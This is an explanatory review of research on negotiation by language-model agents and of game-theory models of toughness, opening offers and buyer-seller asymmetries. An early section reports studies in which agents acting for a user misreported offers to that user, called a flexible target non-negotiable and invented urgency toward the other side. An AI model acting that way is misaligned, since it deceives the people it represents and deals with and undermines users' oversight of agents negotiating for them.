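In one negotiation, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. Such false firmness barely correlated with earnings (0.08), while opening offers had a stronger correlation (0.39).

The gains came mostly in the simplest games. Agents with a user earned 36 per cent more in a plain price negotiation and 26 per cent more when dividing $100. In the two games where players divided several kinds of items, the average change was about zero. This makes sense because extra firmness is more useful for claiming a share than for finding a trade.

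The higher earnings evidently came from what the user told the agents, not from the mere presence of a user. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you". When an ordinary first conversation was followed by neutral replies, the gain was 7.0 per cent, about half the full amount.

Some of that benefit may have come from the advice of a more capable model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gained 19.0 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. But GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6 per cent when another copy of it played the user, so a difference in ability can't be the whole explanation. Pan and colleagues tested only simulated users, and a human user anxious to close the deal could make an agent softer.

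A user's involvement also made agents less reliable. Agents gave the other side false information, invented urgency or proposed terms outside the negotiation in 5.5 per cent of cases, against 2.6 per cent without a user. In 14.3 per cent of cases, they misled their own user, for example by misreporting an offer. These errors brought no measurable gain. A user who approves the final price therefore can't assume that the agent has described the alternatives accurately.

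### Training an agent to refuse

Developers can also build firmness into a model through training. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which one agent, the requester, asks another, the holder, for money. The holder starts with $100 and is told to keep as much as it reasonably can. The requester may appeal to emotion or reason but may not threaten or deceive. Fifteen agents played each other in both roles across 1,049 games.

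The holder's identity accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in how much money changed hands, and the requester's identity for 2 per cent. The figures were 22 and 4 per cent after excluding three holders that gave away almost nothing and two that the researchers had specially trained.

The wording of the appeal also mattered little. The requester asked on behalf of one person in need in half the games and on behalf of a group in the other half. This changed the messages considerably, as 80 per cent of the appeals for one person named an individual, compared with 44 per cent of those for a group. Yet the holders gave away 19.8 per cent of their money after appeals for one person and 22.0 per cent after appeals for a group, a difference that could easily be chance. This tests only one change of wording, so a different appeal might still work.

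A holder's first reply was the best predictor of how firm it would be. Holders that more often refused the opening request gave away less overall (a rank correlation of −0.73). Holders whose first gift was $5 or less gave away everything in 4 per cent of games, compared with 80 per cent when the first gift was between $25 and $50.

To test whether training could change this habit, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant tries to persuade someone and which contain almost no refusals. As a holder, the original model gave away 12 per cent of its money, and the retrained model 84 per cent. A company that trains an assistant to sell could make it a much weaker buyer without noticing.

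Training could also make a model firmer. A smaller model at first gave away 95 per cent of its money, but only 1 per cent after learning from games in which two very firm holders had kept all of theirs. When the researchers trained the same small model to be a better requester, it won 99 per cent from the original holder but only 2 per cent from the firm one.

This game rewards refusal more than an ordinary negotiation does. The requester has nothing to give in return, so a holder that always refuses gets a perfect score, whereas a seller that always refused would never sell anything. The holder may also matter partly because it is instructed to keep the money, and some models follow such instructions more strictly than others.

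When a sale can benefit both sides, an agent has to learn when to hold out and when to agree. The Yale researchers tried to teach this to two small open models, first by training them to imitate negotiations played by DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the share the models won but lowered their deal rates. The researchers then had the models practise against GPT-4.1 and rewarded good results. Deal rates recovered, but the models lost some of the share they had gained. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which gave the models no way to tell a sensible refusal from a bad deal.

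## How does the answer depend on what the other side does?

Most of the results so far are averages over the opponents in each study. But a hard line earns more against someone who gives way than against someone equally hard, so the best strategy against one opponent can be the worst against another. In theory, a negotiator who meets the other side only once should press a soft opponent and go easier on a tough one. In practice, people often answer toughness with toughness, which costs them money at the time but can discourage others from being tough with them later.

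### Two strategies, four outcomes

In an invented example, a buyer and a seller have 100 to divide, and each decides before the talks whether to be tough or soft. Two soft sides always agree and get 50 each. If only one side is tough, they reach a deal nine times in ten and the tough side takes 70, so it averages 63 and the soft side averages 27. Two tough sides agree on an even split half the time and otherwise get nothing, so each averages 25.

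| | Seller is soft | Seller is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is soft** | 50 each | Buyer 27, seller 63 |
| **Buyer is tough** | Buyer 63, seller 27 | 25 each |

Against a soft seller, the buyer gets 63 by being tough and 50 by being soft. Against a tough seller, the buyer gets 25 by being tough and 27 by being soft. The buyer therefore does better by taking the opposite approach to the seller's. The two sides' combined gains fall from 100 when both are soft to 90 when one is tough and 50 when both are tough, entirely because of failed deals.

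Game theorists call this kind of game "chicken", after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma over hidden priorities, in which each side did better by concealing them, whatever the other side did. Here, once one side is tough and the other soft, neither can gain by switching. Each would rather be the tough one, so both have a reason to look immovable early on, and if both succeed, their joint gains are lowest.

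A buyer who can't tell what the seller will do earns more on average by being tough, unless the chance of meeting a tough seller is above 13 in 15, or about 87 per cent. At that chance, being tough and being soft both earn about 30 on average. If everyone in a market reasoned this way, toughness would spread until about 87 per cent of negotiators were tough, and the average negotiator would earn about 30 instead of the 50 they could all have had.

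Yielding to a tough opponent is only slightly better than being tough in return, 27 against 25. The two would be equal if two tough sides reached a deal 54 per cent of the time instead of half. At 60 per cent, each tough side would average 30, and toughness would be the best reply to everyone. Extreme toughness can also fail against ordinary opponents, as it did in the German factory experiment by Mertes and colleagues.

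### When neither side knows the other's limit

Two negotiators can lose worthwhile deals by hiding their limits, even if neither adopts a tough manner. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, modelled this with sealed offers. The buyer privately knows the most it will pay, v, and the seller privately knows the least it will accept, c. In the standard example, v and c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two. Otherwise there is no deal.

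If both write down their true limits, they trade whenever v is above c. Averaged over all possible pairs, including those that don't trade, the total gain is 1/6.

But a buyer facing an honest seller can do better by bidding low. With a bid of b, the buyer has a probability b of getting a deal, since that is how often the seller's price is below b. The seller's price then averages b/2, so the midpoint averages 3b/4. The buyer's expected gain is:

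b × (v − 3b/4)

The buyer's expected gain is highest when the bid is two-thirds of the buyer's limit. A buyer with a limit of 0.9 expects to gain about 0.20 by honestly bidding 0.9, and 0.27 by bidding 0.6.

A similar calculation shows that the seller's best reply is to ask for two thirds of its limit, c, plus one third of the highest bid the buyer might make. A seller with a limit of 0.3 should ask for 0.53 if buyers are honest, because bids can then be as high as 1. If buyers bid only two thirds of their limits, the seller should ask for 0.42. As in the two-by-two game, the seller does best by being softer when the buyer is tougher, though it should still ask for more than its limit.

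In the model's linear equilibrium, each side's rule is the best reply to the other's:

- buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12
- seller's asking price = 2c/3 + 1/4

The bid reaches the asking price only if the buyer's limit is at least 1/4 above the seller's. A buyer with a limit of 0.6 and a seller with a limit of 0.4 could gain 0.2 between them, but the buyer bids 0.48 and the seller asks for 0.52, so they don't trade and neither gains anything.

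Let d be the difference v − c. Positive values of d have density 1 − d, so the expected total gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1. That is 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. The two sides miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals but lose only 16 per cent of the possible gain, because the deals they miss are the least valuable.

Negotiators who misjudge each other get different results. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) considers traders who expect the other side's offers to be spread evenly over the whole range, as honest offers would be, and so bid or ask too aggressively. It also considers traders who expect to meet one of these aggressive traders and who therefore make less aggressive offers. The table applies these rules to the example, with the possible gain rescaled to 100.

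| What the two sides do | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Buyer bids 2v/3, seller is honest | 67 | 22 | 89 |
| Each makes the best reply to an honest opponent | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Each makes the best reply to an opponent who does that | 46 | 46 | 93 |
| Equilibrium | 42 | 42 | 84 |

The totals in the first three rows are almost the same as in the invented game. The fourth row shows that two negotiators who both expect a tough opponent can do better than they would at equilibrium, because each makes a more moderate offer than the other's behavior warrants.

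Better rules can't remove the loss if both sides reply optimally to each other. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that when the two sides' ranges of possible limits overlap, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile deal, and that in this example none can achieve more than 84 per cent of the possible joint gains.

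### How people answer toughness and concessions

People sometimes respond in kind even when another reply would earn them more. In the factory experiment, most buyers who received only small concessions were tough in return and gave up a profitable deal. The pooled studies by Hüffmeier and colleagues show that people also reciprocate softness, since the soft line worked best for negotiators who accurately matched what they received.

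People also respond to how an opponent's demands change, and an opponent who makes large concessions gives them a sense of achievement. Ward, Disston and colleagues, in *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation*, describe a 1972 experiment by Benton, Kelley and Liebling. Some participants faced an opponent who made extreme demands and then compromised, while others faced one who demanded less from the start but refused to compromise. The first group felt more responsible for the outcome and more satisfied with it.

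Hilty and Carnevale (1993) found that moving from tough to soft, the "black-hat/white-hat" or bad cop, good cop strategy, was effective at drawing concessions. The risk is that the other side may leave before the negotiator softens. About a third of the factory negotiations failed when the seller started tough and matched later.

### Why matching protects a negotiator

Refusing to yield to a tough opponent can benefit a negotiator who will face that opponent again, even though it looks irrational in a single negotiation. Suppose the buyer and seller from the two-by-two game negotiate ten contracts in a row. The seller could always be soft, or could start soft and then copy the buyer's previous move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat.

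| Seller's strategy | Buyer is always tough | Buyer is always soft |
|---|---|---|
| Always soft | Seller 270, buyer 630 | 500 each |
| Tit-for-tat | Seller 252, buyer 288 | 500 each |

Against a tough buyer, a seller who plays tit-for-tat earns 18 points less than one who gives in every time. But tit-for-tat also cuts the buyer's total from 630 to 288, well below the 500 the buyer could earn by being soft. A buyer who understands this has good reason to cooperate with a tit-for-tat seller, but to stay tough with one who always gives in.

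The protection depends on both sides expecting further contracts. In the tenth and last contract, the buyer can be tough without suffering for it later, and finish with 513 instead of 500. A seller who expects this has less reason to be soft in the tenth contract, which weakens the incentive to cooperate in the ninth, and so on. This reasoning is harder to apply when the two sides don't know which contract will be the last.

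Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to mistakes. If two tit-for-tat negotiators are cooperating and one misreads a soft move as tough, they start taking turns being tough. Each then averages 45 per contract instead of 50, and a second misreading can leave both being tough and getting 25 each. A negotiator can limit the damage by occasionally not retaliating against a tough move.

Matching can also work within a single negotiation if the sides concede in small steps. A buyer who raises an offer by 5 and sees the seller come down by 1 can raise it by only 1 next time. The buyer has then given away 4 more than the seller, a much smaller loss than if the buyer had gone straight to their limit. But two negotiators who each wait for the other to move may never reach a deal.

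### Yielding and stubborn opponents in agent tournaments

Researchers who build negotiating software classify agents by how they respond to an opponent. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders*, use four types, which they take from Baarslag and colleagues:

- A conceder gives ground whatever the opponent does.
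- A competitor holds firm whatever the opponent does.
- A matcher concedes when the opponent concedes.
- An inverter does the reverse of what the opponent does.

An inverter follows the best replies from the two-by-two game, while a matcher gives up some of that immediate gain to avoid rewarding toughness.

*Strategic Tool Enhanced AI Agent for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Kitashima, Higa and Fujita, 2026) tested a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, against opponents with known concession schedules. They negotiated over six issues with five options each, which gave 15,625 possible packages. In one version the model decided everything itself, and in the other it had to consult a tool at every turn. The tool could suggest a move from one of five strategies, including early concession, late concession and tit-for-tat. Each pairing played ten times. These are the model's average utilities against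 some of the opponents.

| Opponent | Model alone | Model with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes early | 0.857 | 0.879 |
| Concedes steadily | 0.623 | 0.628 |
| Concedes late | 0.336 | 0.396 |
| HardHeaded, a stubborn agent | 0.187 | 0.233 |
| Tit-for-tat, one-step memory | 0.884 | 0.938 |
| Tit-for-tat, two-step memory | 0.744 | 0.942 |

The model's score depended far more on the opponent than on the tool. Without the tool, the model scored more than four times as high against the early conceder as against HardHeaded. The tool raised its average over all nine opponents from 0.542 to 0.628, which Kitashima and colleagues attribute to a reduction in both early concessions and excessive stubbornness.

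With the tool, the model reached a deal in every negotiation, including those with HardHeaded. HardHeaded therefore lost no deals by being stubborn, like a tough negotiator whose opponent always gives way. With six issues, both sides can do well from the same deal, so the model's high scores against tit-for-tat opponents don't mean that it exploited them. Kitashima and colleagues report the opponents' utility only as an average over all nine, 0.560, which doesn't show how well the tit-for-tat opponents did.

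Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, built a larger version of the two-by-two table. Nine language model variants, agents trained by trial and error, and agents following simple fixed strategies negotiated over how to divide items they valued differently. In this "meta-game", a player's move is to choose which agent to send. The researchers estimated what each agent earns against each other agent, then looked for equilibria, where no player could gain by sending a different one.

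This method can expose an agent that does well on average only because the other entrants are easy to beat. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o gave the best combination of total value and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models of the time showed systematic weaknesses against a rigid strategy called "Tough". More detailed strategic advice in the prompt reduced the agents' obvious mistakes. Newer models have since replaced the ones ranked here, but the test is still useful. Developers should check how a soft agent does against an opponent that never concedes before they deploy it.

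### Do models adjust to their counterpart?

The two-by-two game is useful only to a negotiator who can recognise what kind of opponent they face and act on it. TERMS-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, tests both abilities. Its simulated counterparts can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive, and the agent being tested isn't told which type it faces. With each new offer, a conciliatory counterpart concedes a larger share of the gap between its last offer and its limit.

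The counterparts also belong to six families:

| Family | What the agent faces |
|---|---|
| Candid | Prices that depend mainly on the counterpart's private situation, with revealing messages |
| Taciturn | Similar pricing, with messages that reveal little |
| Expressive | Prices that react more to the agent's own moves, with revealing messages |
| Strategic | Similar pricing to Expressive, with messages that reveal little |
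| Stochastic | Erratic prices and unreliable messages |
| Adversarial | Hard bargaining, messages that apply pressure and a mostly aggressive stance |

Adversarial counterparts left most agents with their smallest share. More surprisingly, all 13 language models earned less when the counterpart's messages gave useful clues to its stance than when they didn't, by about 1 to 6 per cent of the agreement zone. The simulator chose every price before the counterpart's message was written, so the agents would have lost nothing by ignoring the tone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them behave erratically. That fits the losses, though this comparison can't separate the effects of the two reactions.

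Better information about the opponent didn't reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues gave agents the exact probability that the opponent was of each type, calculated from the negotiation so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1 per cent of the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal policy for the simulator. Telling it the opponent's actual limit, urgency and stance closed the whole gap. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing even from being told all three, so its problem was choosing the right move rather than identifying the opponent.

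Each model also kept much the same style against every family. Some opened high and held firm, others opened high and conceded, and none changed category with the counterpart. Shah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with older, smaller models. Those models stuck to fixed points near the ends of the agreement zone, regardless of who had more bargaining power, while people adapted to the situation.

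A fixed style can reduce a negotiator's gains even when it is tough. TERMS-Bench includes rules that concede 30, 10 or 1 per cent of the remaining distance with every offer.

| Concession per offer | Deal rate | Share in completed deals | Share counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 |
| 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The softest of the three rules did best on every measure. A rule that hardly moves its own offer probably closes most of its deals by accepting the counterpart's offer, so the counterpart sets the price. But Claude Opus 4.6 earned 0.694, far more than any fixed rule, so conceding quickly isn't the best policy in this test.

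### Aggressive offers to partners who accept any gain

One experiment seems to contradict the two-by-two game, because the most aggressive group created the most value. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three traded coloured chips. Every player valued a green chip at 50 cents, so green chips worked like money. Each player had their own private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing trades, three each, which the others could accept or refuse.

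The researchers compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and purpose-built Bayesian agents. These agents start with every possible set of values for the other players and rule out those that don't fit the players' decisions. They then propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves, allowing for the chance of refusal. Every group contained only one kind of player.

| Players | Share of the possible total gain | Typical proposals |
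|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Ask for more chips than they offer, often refused |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% | People offer about one chip for one; GPT-4o often offers more than it asks for |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Often offers more than it asks for |

These figures are totals for the whole group, so they don't show that aggressive agents took value from softer ones. Aggressive offers can coexist with a high total. Suppose one player values blue chips at 90 cents each, another values them at 20 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. If the first player buys two blue chips for two green ones, the buyer gains 80 cents and the seller gains 60 cents. If the buyer pays only one green chip, the buyer gains $1.30 and the seller gains 10 cents. The total is $1.40 either way, as long as the seller accepts.

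Bayesian agents are programmed to accept any trade that leaves them better off. They are tough when they propose and soft when they respond, so two tough sides never deadlock over a trade that would benefit both. A refusal also does little harm, since it uses up one turn and gives the others information for their next proposals.

People would probably be less accommodating to a Bayesian agent than other Bayesian agents were. Those in the experiment mostly proposed even exchanges, although they were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. Qian and colleagues suggest that they expected others to reject unfair offers, so a Bayesian agent that asked them for two chips in return for one might be refused more often. GPT-4o agents usually accepted each other's offers and often proposed trades that favoured the other side, so they might have given a Bayesian agent even more than it got from other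 Bayesian agents.

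## Why might a strategy pay a seller and cost a buyer?

When buyer and seller negotiate only a price, their positions are symmetric. Suppose again that the seller will take no less than 50 and the buyer will pay no more than 100. A seller who opens at 95 and comes down by 2 at a time is using the same strategy as a buyer who opens at 55 and goes up by 2 at a time. Subtracting any price from 150 swaps the two sides' gains. For example, the buyer gains 40 at a price of 60, and the seller gains 40 at a price of 90. Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game has the same symmetry. At its equilibrium, a seller with a limit of 0.3 asks for 0.15 above it, and a buyer with a limit of 0.7 bids 0.15 below it.

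Theory alone therefore doesn't explain why assertiveness seemed to help sellers and hurt buyers in Huang and Hadfi's simulation. The difference must come from the setting, the negotiators or how the researchers measured assertiveness. The buyer's loss most likely comes from the measurement, because when researchers assign a tough style instead of inferring it from the conversation, it improves the price for both roles, though often more for sellers.

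Buyers or sellers may get better prices whatever strategy they use, or a strategy may work better in one role than in the other. These two asymmetries are easy to confuse. If an average price of 60 favors buyers, a tougher manner could still improve the price by 5 for either side. Most research on roles concerns the first asymmetry, but the question here concerns the second.

### People as buyers and sellers

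Psychologists have mainly studied how being a buyer or a seller makes people think about money. Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale (1985) ran a simulated market in which some negotiators saw their payoffs as profits and others saw them as losses. Those who saw profits completed more deals. The usual explanation is that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so someone who experiences every concession as a loss is more willing to risk ending without a deal.

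Neale, Huber and Northcraft (1987) applied this idea to the roles of buyer and seller. Because buyers hand over money and sellers receive it, the role alone may lead buyers to think about losses and resist harder. In experiments of this kind, buyers tended to do better than sellers even when the payoffs were symmetrical.

Later research by Appelt, Higgins and colleagues suggests that the same motive can work differently for buyers and sellers. In their account, buying suits people who focus on avoiding losses, and selling suits people who focus on making gains. Negotiators whose focus matched their role were more demanding. This is an interaction between person and role, but it concerns what motivates people to be tough, not whether toughness gets them a better deal.

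People in Kwon and colleagues' study also did about 6 points better as buyers. But the parties were arguing about a refund, negative reviews and an apology, so their positions weren't symmetrical to begin with.

None of this suggests that toughness costs human buyers money. Tough buyers on Craigslist got larger discounts than warm ones, and Barry and Friedman found almost the same negligible correlation between agreeableness and gain for buyers as for sellers.

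### Competitive agents do better in both roles

Jeon and colleagues assigned personas to both sides in 1,737 simulated sales. They counted a price above 50, the middle of the agreement zone, as a win for the seller and one below 50 as a win for the buyer.

| Persona | Wins as seller | Wins as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 63% |
| Cunning | 64% | 62% |
| Selfish | 51% | 55% |
| Desperate | 44% | 61% |
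| None | 33% | 48% |
| Cooperative | 16% | 42% |
| Altruistic | 15% | 44% |

Competitive sellers got an average price of 55.96, compared with 43.63 for altruistic sellers. Competitive buyers paid 46.38, compared with 52.33 for altruistic buyers. A competitive style therefore helped buyers as well as sellers, whereas the negative coefficient for assertive buyers suggests that assertiveness hurts them.

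The competitive persona got both sides better prices, but it helped sellers more. Compared with having no persona, it raised a seller's price by 8.4 and lowered a buyer's by 4.6. In a statistical model that Jeon and colleagues trained to predict the price, a competitive seller raised the prediction by 7.33 on average, and a competitive buyer lowered it by 2.71.

Buyers won more games overall (53 per cent, against 41 per cent for sellers), but sellers gained more from being competitive. Evidence about which role wins more often therefore can't establish which role gains more from a strategy, or the reverse.

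The personas changed the agents' goals as well as their manner. One competitive buyer was prompted to make sure it spent as little as possible, which should lower the price whatever its tone. The averages may also hide some failures, because games without a deal counted as draws. The average price for all 96 draws is exactly 50, which suggests that the researchers entered failed games as even splits. But only 4 per cent of competitive agents' games were draws in either role, so failed games can't account for much of their advantage.

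### Who names the first price?

In Jeon and colleagues' game, the seller always made the first offer. In both of Huang and Hadfi's sample conversations, the buyer asked for the price, so the seller also named the first number. A seller who goes first can make the opening price as ambitious as it likes, while the buyer can only react to it.

Opening figures strongly influence language models. Cosentino and colleagues ran 123 negotiations over a sedan, and the final price closely followed the first price proposed but was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price.

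Takenami and colleagues directly tested the effect of sellers' opening offers with four models. The table converts their average results into prices for an item listed at $100, with a buyer's target of $60. The last column shows the prices when the researchers warned the buyer about the tactic and suggested ways to resist it.

| Model playing both sides | No special tactic | Seller opens above its target | Same, with buyer warned |
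|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $89 | $99 | $98 |
| GPT-4 | $82 | $97 | $94 |
| Llama 3 | $76 | $94 | $89 |
| Qwen2.5 | $87 | $99 | $93 |

In one of their examples, the seller hoped to let an apartment for $2,550 and the buyer hoped to get it for $1,530. Without the tactic, the seller opened at $2,550 and the two agreed on $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they agreed on $2,450. The buyer's first counteroffer was its target of $1,530 both times, so it had no room to make a concession and still reach that target.

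The buyer paid $300 more in the second conversation but rated the process and the relationship higher. Takenami and colleagues suggest the buyer saw the seller's reduction from $2,750 as a success.

A persistent buyer can avoid much of this loss. In a similar negotiation over the apartment, the seller opened at $2,850 and a GPT-4o buyer with information about the tactic settled for $2,400. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, faced the same opening offer, kept pushing towards its target and paid $1,950. Across all the items, o1 also got lower prices than GPT-4o against the same seller model. Its longer reasoning may have helped in several ways, but its persistence clearly didn't raise the price it paid.

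Buyers can also benefit from an extreme opening offer. Takenami and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Xia and colleagues (2024) in which buyers lowered the price by opening with a low offer. The advantage therefore goes to whichever side makes the opening offer. This could explain why assertive sellers earn more when they always go first, but not why an assertive buyer would pay more than a gentler one.

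### The list price and the instructions

Huang and Hadfi's instructions also allowed only the buyer to accept a worse price than its target. Takenami and colleagues kept this clause and explain that it was meant to prevent too many negotiations from breaking down.

The seller also had the only description of the product. A seller who wanted to press the buyer could point out that a phone was in like-new condition, and the buyer had no facts to answer with. Huang and Hadfi found that sellers used every strategy buyers used, plus others such as emphasising their target price.

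These differences probably made it easier for sellers to get concessions from buyers than the reverse. But a buyer who is allowed to pay more should still do at least as well by resisting as by conceding.

A published list price can also work against the seller. In *NegotiationGym* (Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o agents negotiated the sale of a laptop. The public asking price was between $900 and $1,400. The seller's private minimum was $100 to $300 lower, and the buyer's private maximum was between that minimum and the asking price. After each negotiation, an AI coach could read the conversation and add one sentence of strategic advice to an agent's instructions for the next one.

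Coaching helped buyers more than sellers. When only buyers had a coach, buyers got their best results and sellers got their worst. When only sellers had a coach, sellers' utility rose slightly.

The utility scales make this difference more striking. Mangla and colleagues divide the buyer's saving by its budget, but the seller's gain by the much smaller gap between its minimum and its asking price. If the seller asks for $1,200 and would take $1,000, and the buyer can pay $1,100, a $50 change in price alters the seller's utility by 0.25 and the buyer's by only 0.045. A slight rise in the seller's utility therefore means coaching hardly changed the price.

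The public asking price is a more likely cause than the seller's minimum price. A seller can't easily demand more than it has advertised, so it loses the tactic that worked so well for Takenami and colleagues' sellers, while the buyer can still open as low as it likes. Mangla and colleagues suggest that buyers can experiment with counteroffers more freely, while the seller's minimum restricts its choices. This isn't convincing, because the buyer's budget restricts the buyer in the same way.

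Each arrangement had only 20 negotiations, so luck may also have affected the result. Even so, it is a reason not to treat the seller's advantage as a general rule. Coaching only the sellers also led to fewer deals when the researchers halved the maximum length to 10 turns. It left the most value unclaimed, while coaching both sides produced the fewest failed negotiations.

### Who can end the talks?

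In Luca and colleagues' simulations, the seller could change its offer, but only the buyer could close the deal or end the talks. After every message from the buyer, another model classified the buyer's decision as accepting, rejecting or continuing.

The researchers assigned emotions independently to both sides. These are the percentages of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Emotion | When the buyer had it | When the seller had it |
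|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 5.95% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| None | 15.3% | 12.3% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 17.98% |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 10.3% |

Impossible budgets kept all the agreement rates low, but the buyer's emotion affected them much more than the seller's did. Angry buyers rejected the deal in 87 per cent of negotiations, usually after about six turns, while negotiations with neutral buyers lasted about eleven. Luca and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the fact that the buyer made the final decision. An angry seller could only make an unattractive offer, which the buyer might still accept.

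The instructions for each emotion seem to be written for sellers. They include "resist aggressive discount requests" for an angry agent and protecting margins for a fearful one, neither of which makes sense for a buyer. That wording probably didn't cause the main result, because angry buyers also failed almost every time when the prompt named only the emotion.

Anger hurt both buyers and sellers, but the harm to sellers doesn't show up in completed deals alone. When angry sellers made a sale, they earned an average of 17.8 per cent over their wholesale cost, compared with 12.8 per cent for neutral sellers, but they made only half as many sales. Multiplying the average margin by the share of negotiations that ended in a sale gives roughly 1.1 per cent per negotiation for angry sellers and 1.6 per cent for neutral ones. Happy sellers had the same margin as angry sellers but sold more often,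 so they averaged about 1.9 per cent.

Control over how a negotiation ends can therefore explain why a hostile manner loses a buyer more deals. It explains Huang and Hadfi's result poorly, because either side could walk away in their simulation and their regressions include only completed sales. Buyers who walk away from expensive offers remove high prices from the average sale price, which should make assertive buyers look better rather than worse.

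### Models play buyers and sellers differently

The same model can be firm in one role and accommodating in the other. Kwon and colleagues gave three models the same dispute and measured how the role affected the score. In this table, a positive number means sellers scored higher than buyers.

| Who negotiated | Seller's score minus buyer's |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +33.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −24.1 |
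| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −10.6 |
| People | −6.4 |

The scenario was the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain why GPT-4o mini favoured the seller and Claude the buyer. The talks also ended differently. GPT-4o mini was much more likely to walk away as a buyer than as a seller. Among people, sellers accepted an offer more often than buyers did, while among Claude agents buyers accepted more often.

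In a study by Cosentino and colleagues, buyers and sellers had the same general instructions, including advice to trade strategically and never give things away without getting something back. Yet sellers played by Qwen3-235B tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to move theirs away from what they thought the seller wanted.

When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers didn't make up for this with a higher price. Sales in which the seller gave way on the model or interior ended at almost the same price as those in which the buyer did, differing by less than $1,000 on average.

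When only the seller was told what the buyer wanted, the buyer's utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is well outside the margin of error, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-R1, buyers gained nearly the same amount (0.070) and sellers lost less (0.016).

Negotiations also failed more often when only the Qwen seller was informed (22 per cent) than when neither side was (13 per cent). The published utilities appear to cover only completed deals. If failures count as zero, the buyer's average stays at about 0.56, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. By that measure, the information harmed the seller without helping the buyer. However, a difference of nine failures in 100 negotiations could be due to chance.

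The competitive persona may have helped Jeon and colleagues' sellers more than their buyers because the models conceded too easily when selling, but conceded less readily when buying and so had less to gain from being told to compete. This explanation wouldn't apply to every model, since DeepSeek-R1 was accommodating as a buyer too.

In Jeon and colleagues' results, the extra benefit to sellers also varies by model. They calculated how strongly personas affected the price in each role. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was 13.0 as a seller and 5.9 as a buyer. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were almost equal, at 5.1 and 5.4. GPT-4 Turbo is the model in their study most closely related to the GPT-4 model that Huang and Hadfi used.

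### Did stubborn sellers make buyers assertive?

Reverse causation would explain why assertive buyers pay more in the deals that go through. The buyer may have become assertive because the seller was already holding out for a high price. The explanations so far could account for assertiveness being less useful to a buyer, or losing the buyer deals, but they give no good reason for the buyer to pay more when a deal is made.

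Studies that assigned a trait or style before the negotiation avoid this problem. Their results have the same direction for sellers and buyers. The units differ between rows, so the results can be compared only within a row.

| Measure | Seller's own result | Buyer's own result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, GPT-4 (Huang and Hadfi) | −0.262 | −0.056 |
| Agreeableness, Llama 3 (Huang and Hadfi) | −0.252 | −0.236 |
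| Agreeableness, GPT-4o mini (Kwon and colleagues) | −3.32 | −2.62 |
| Competitive persona compared with none (Jeon and colleagues) | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| Assertiveness inferred from the conversation (Huang and Hadfi) | +0.23 | −0.11 |

Only the last row changes sign. In Huang and Hadfi's simulation, disagreeable agents also used assertive strategies more often, and disagreeable buyers did slightly better. If those strategies had cost buyers money, disagreeable buyers should have done worse, unless something else about them made up for it.

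Reverse causation alone does not explain why the roles differ. Sellers can also become assertive in response to stubborn buyers, which would make assertiveness look bad for sellers too. A simple model shows what else is needed.

Let s be the amount by which a tougher seller raises the price, and b the amount by which an equally tougher buyer lowers it. Suppose that each side's visible assertiveness is its own toughness plus r times the other side's toughness, so r measures how strongly negotiators respond in kind. If the two sides' toughness is independent and varies equally, the link between visible assertiveness and a negotiator's own gain is proportional to:

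- for the seller: s − rb
- for the buyer: b − rs

If both sides have equal influence on the price, these expressions are the same, and assertiveness looks equally good or bad for buyers and sellers. But if the seller has more influence, the buyer's result is negative when r exceeds b/s. Assertive buyers then pay more on average, even though assertiveness itself always lowers the buyer's price.

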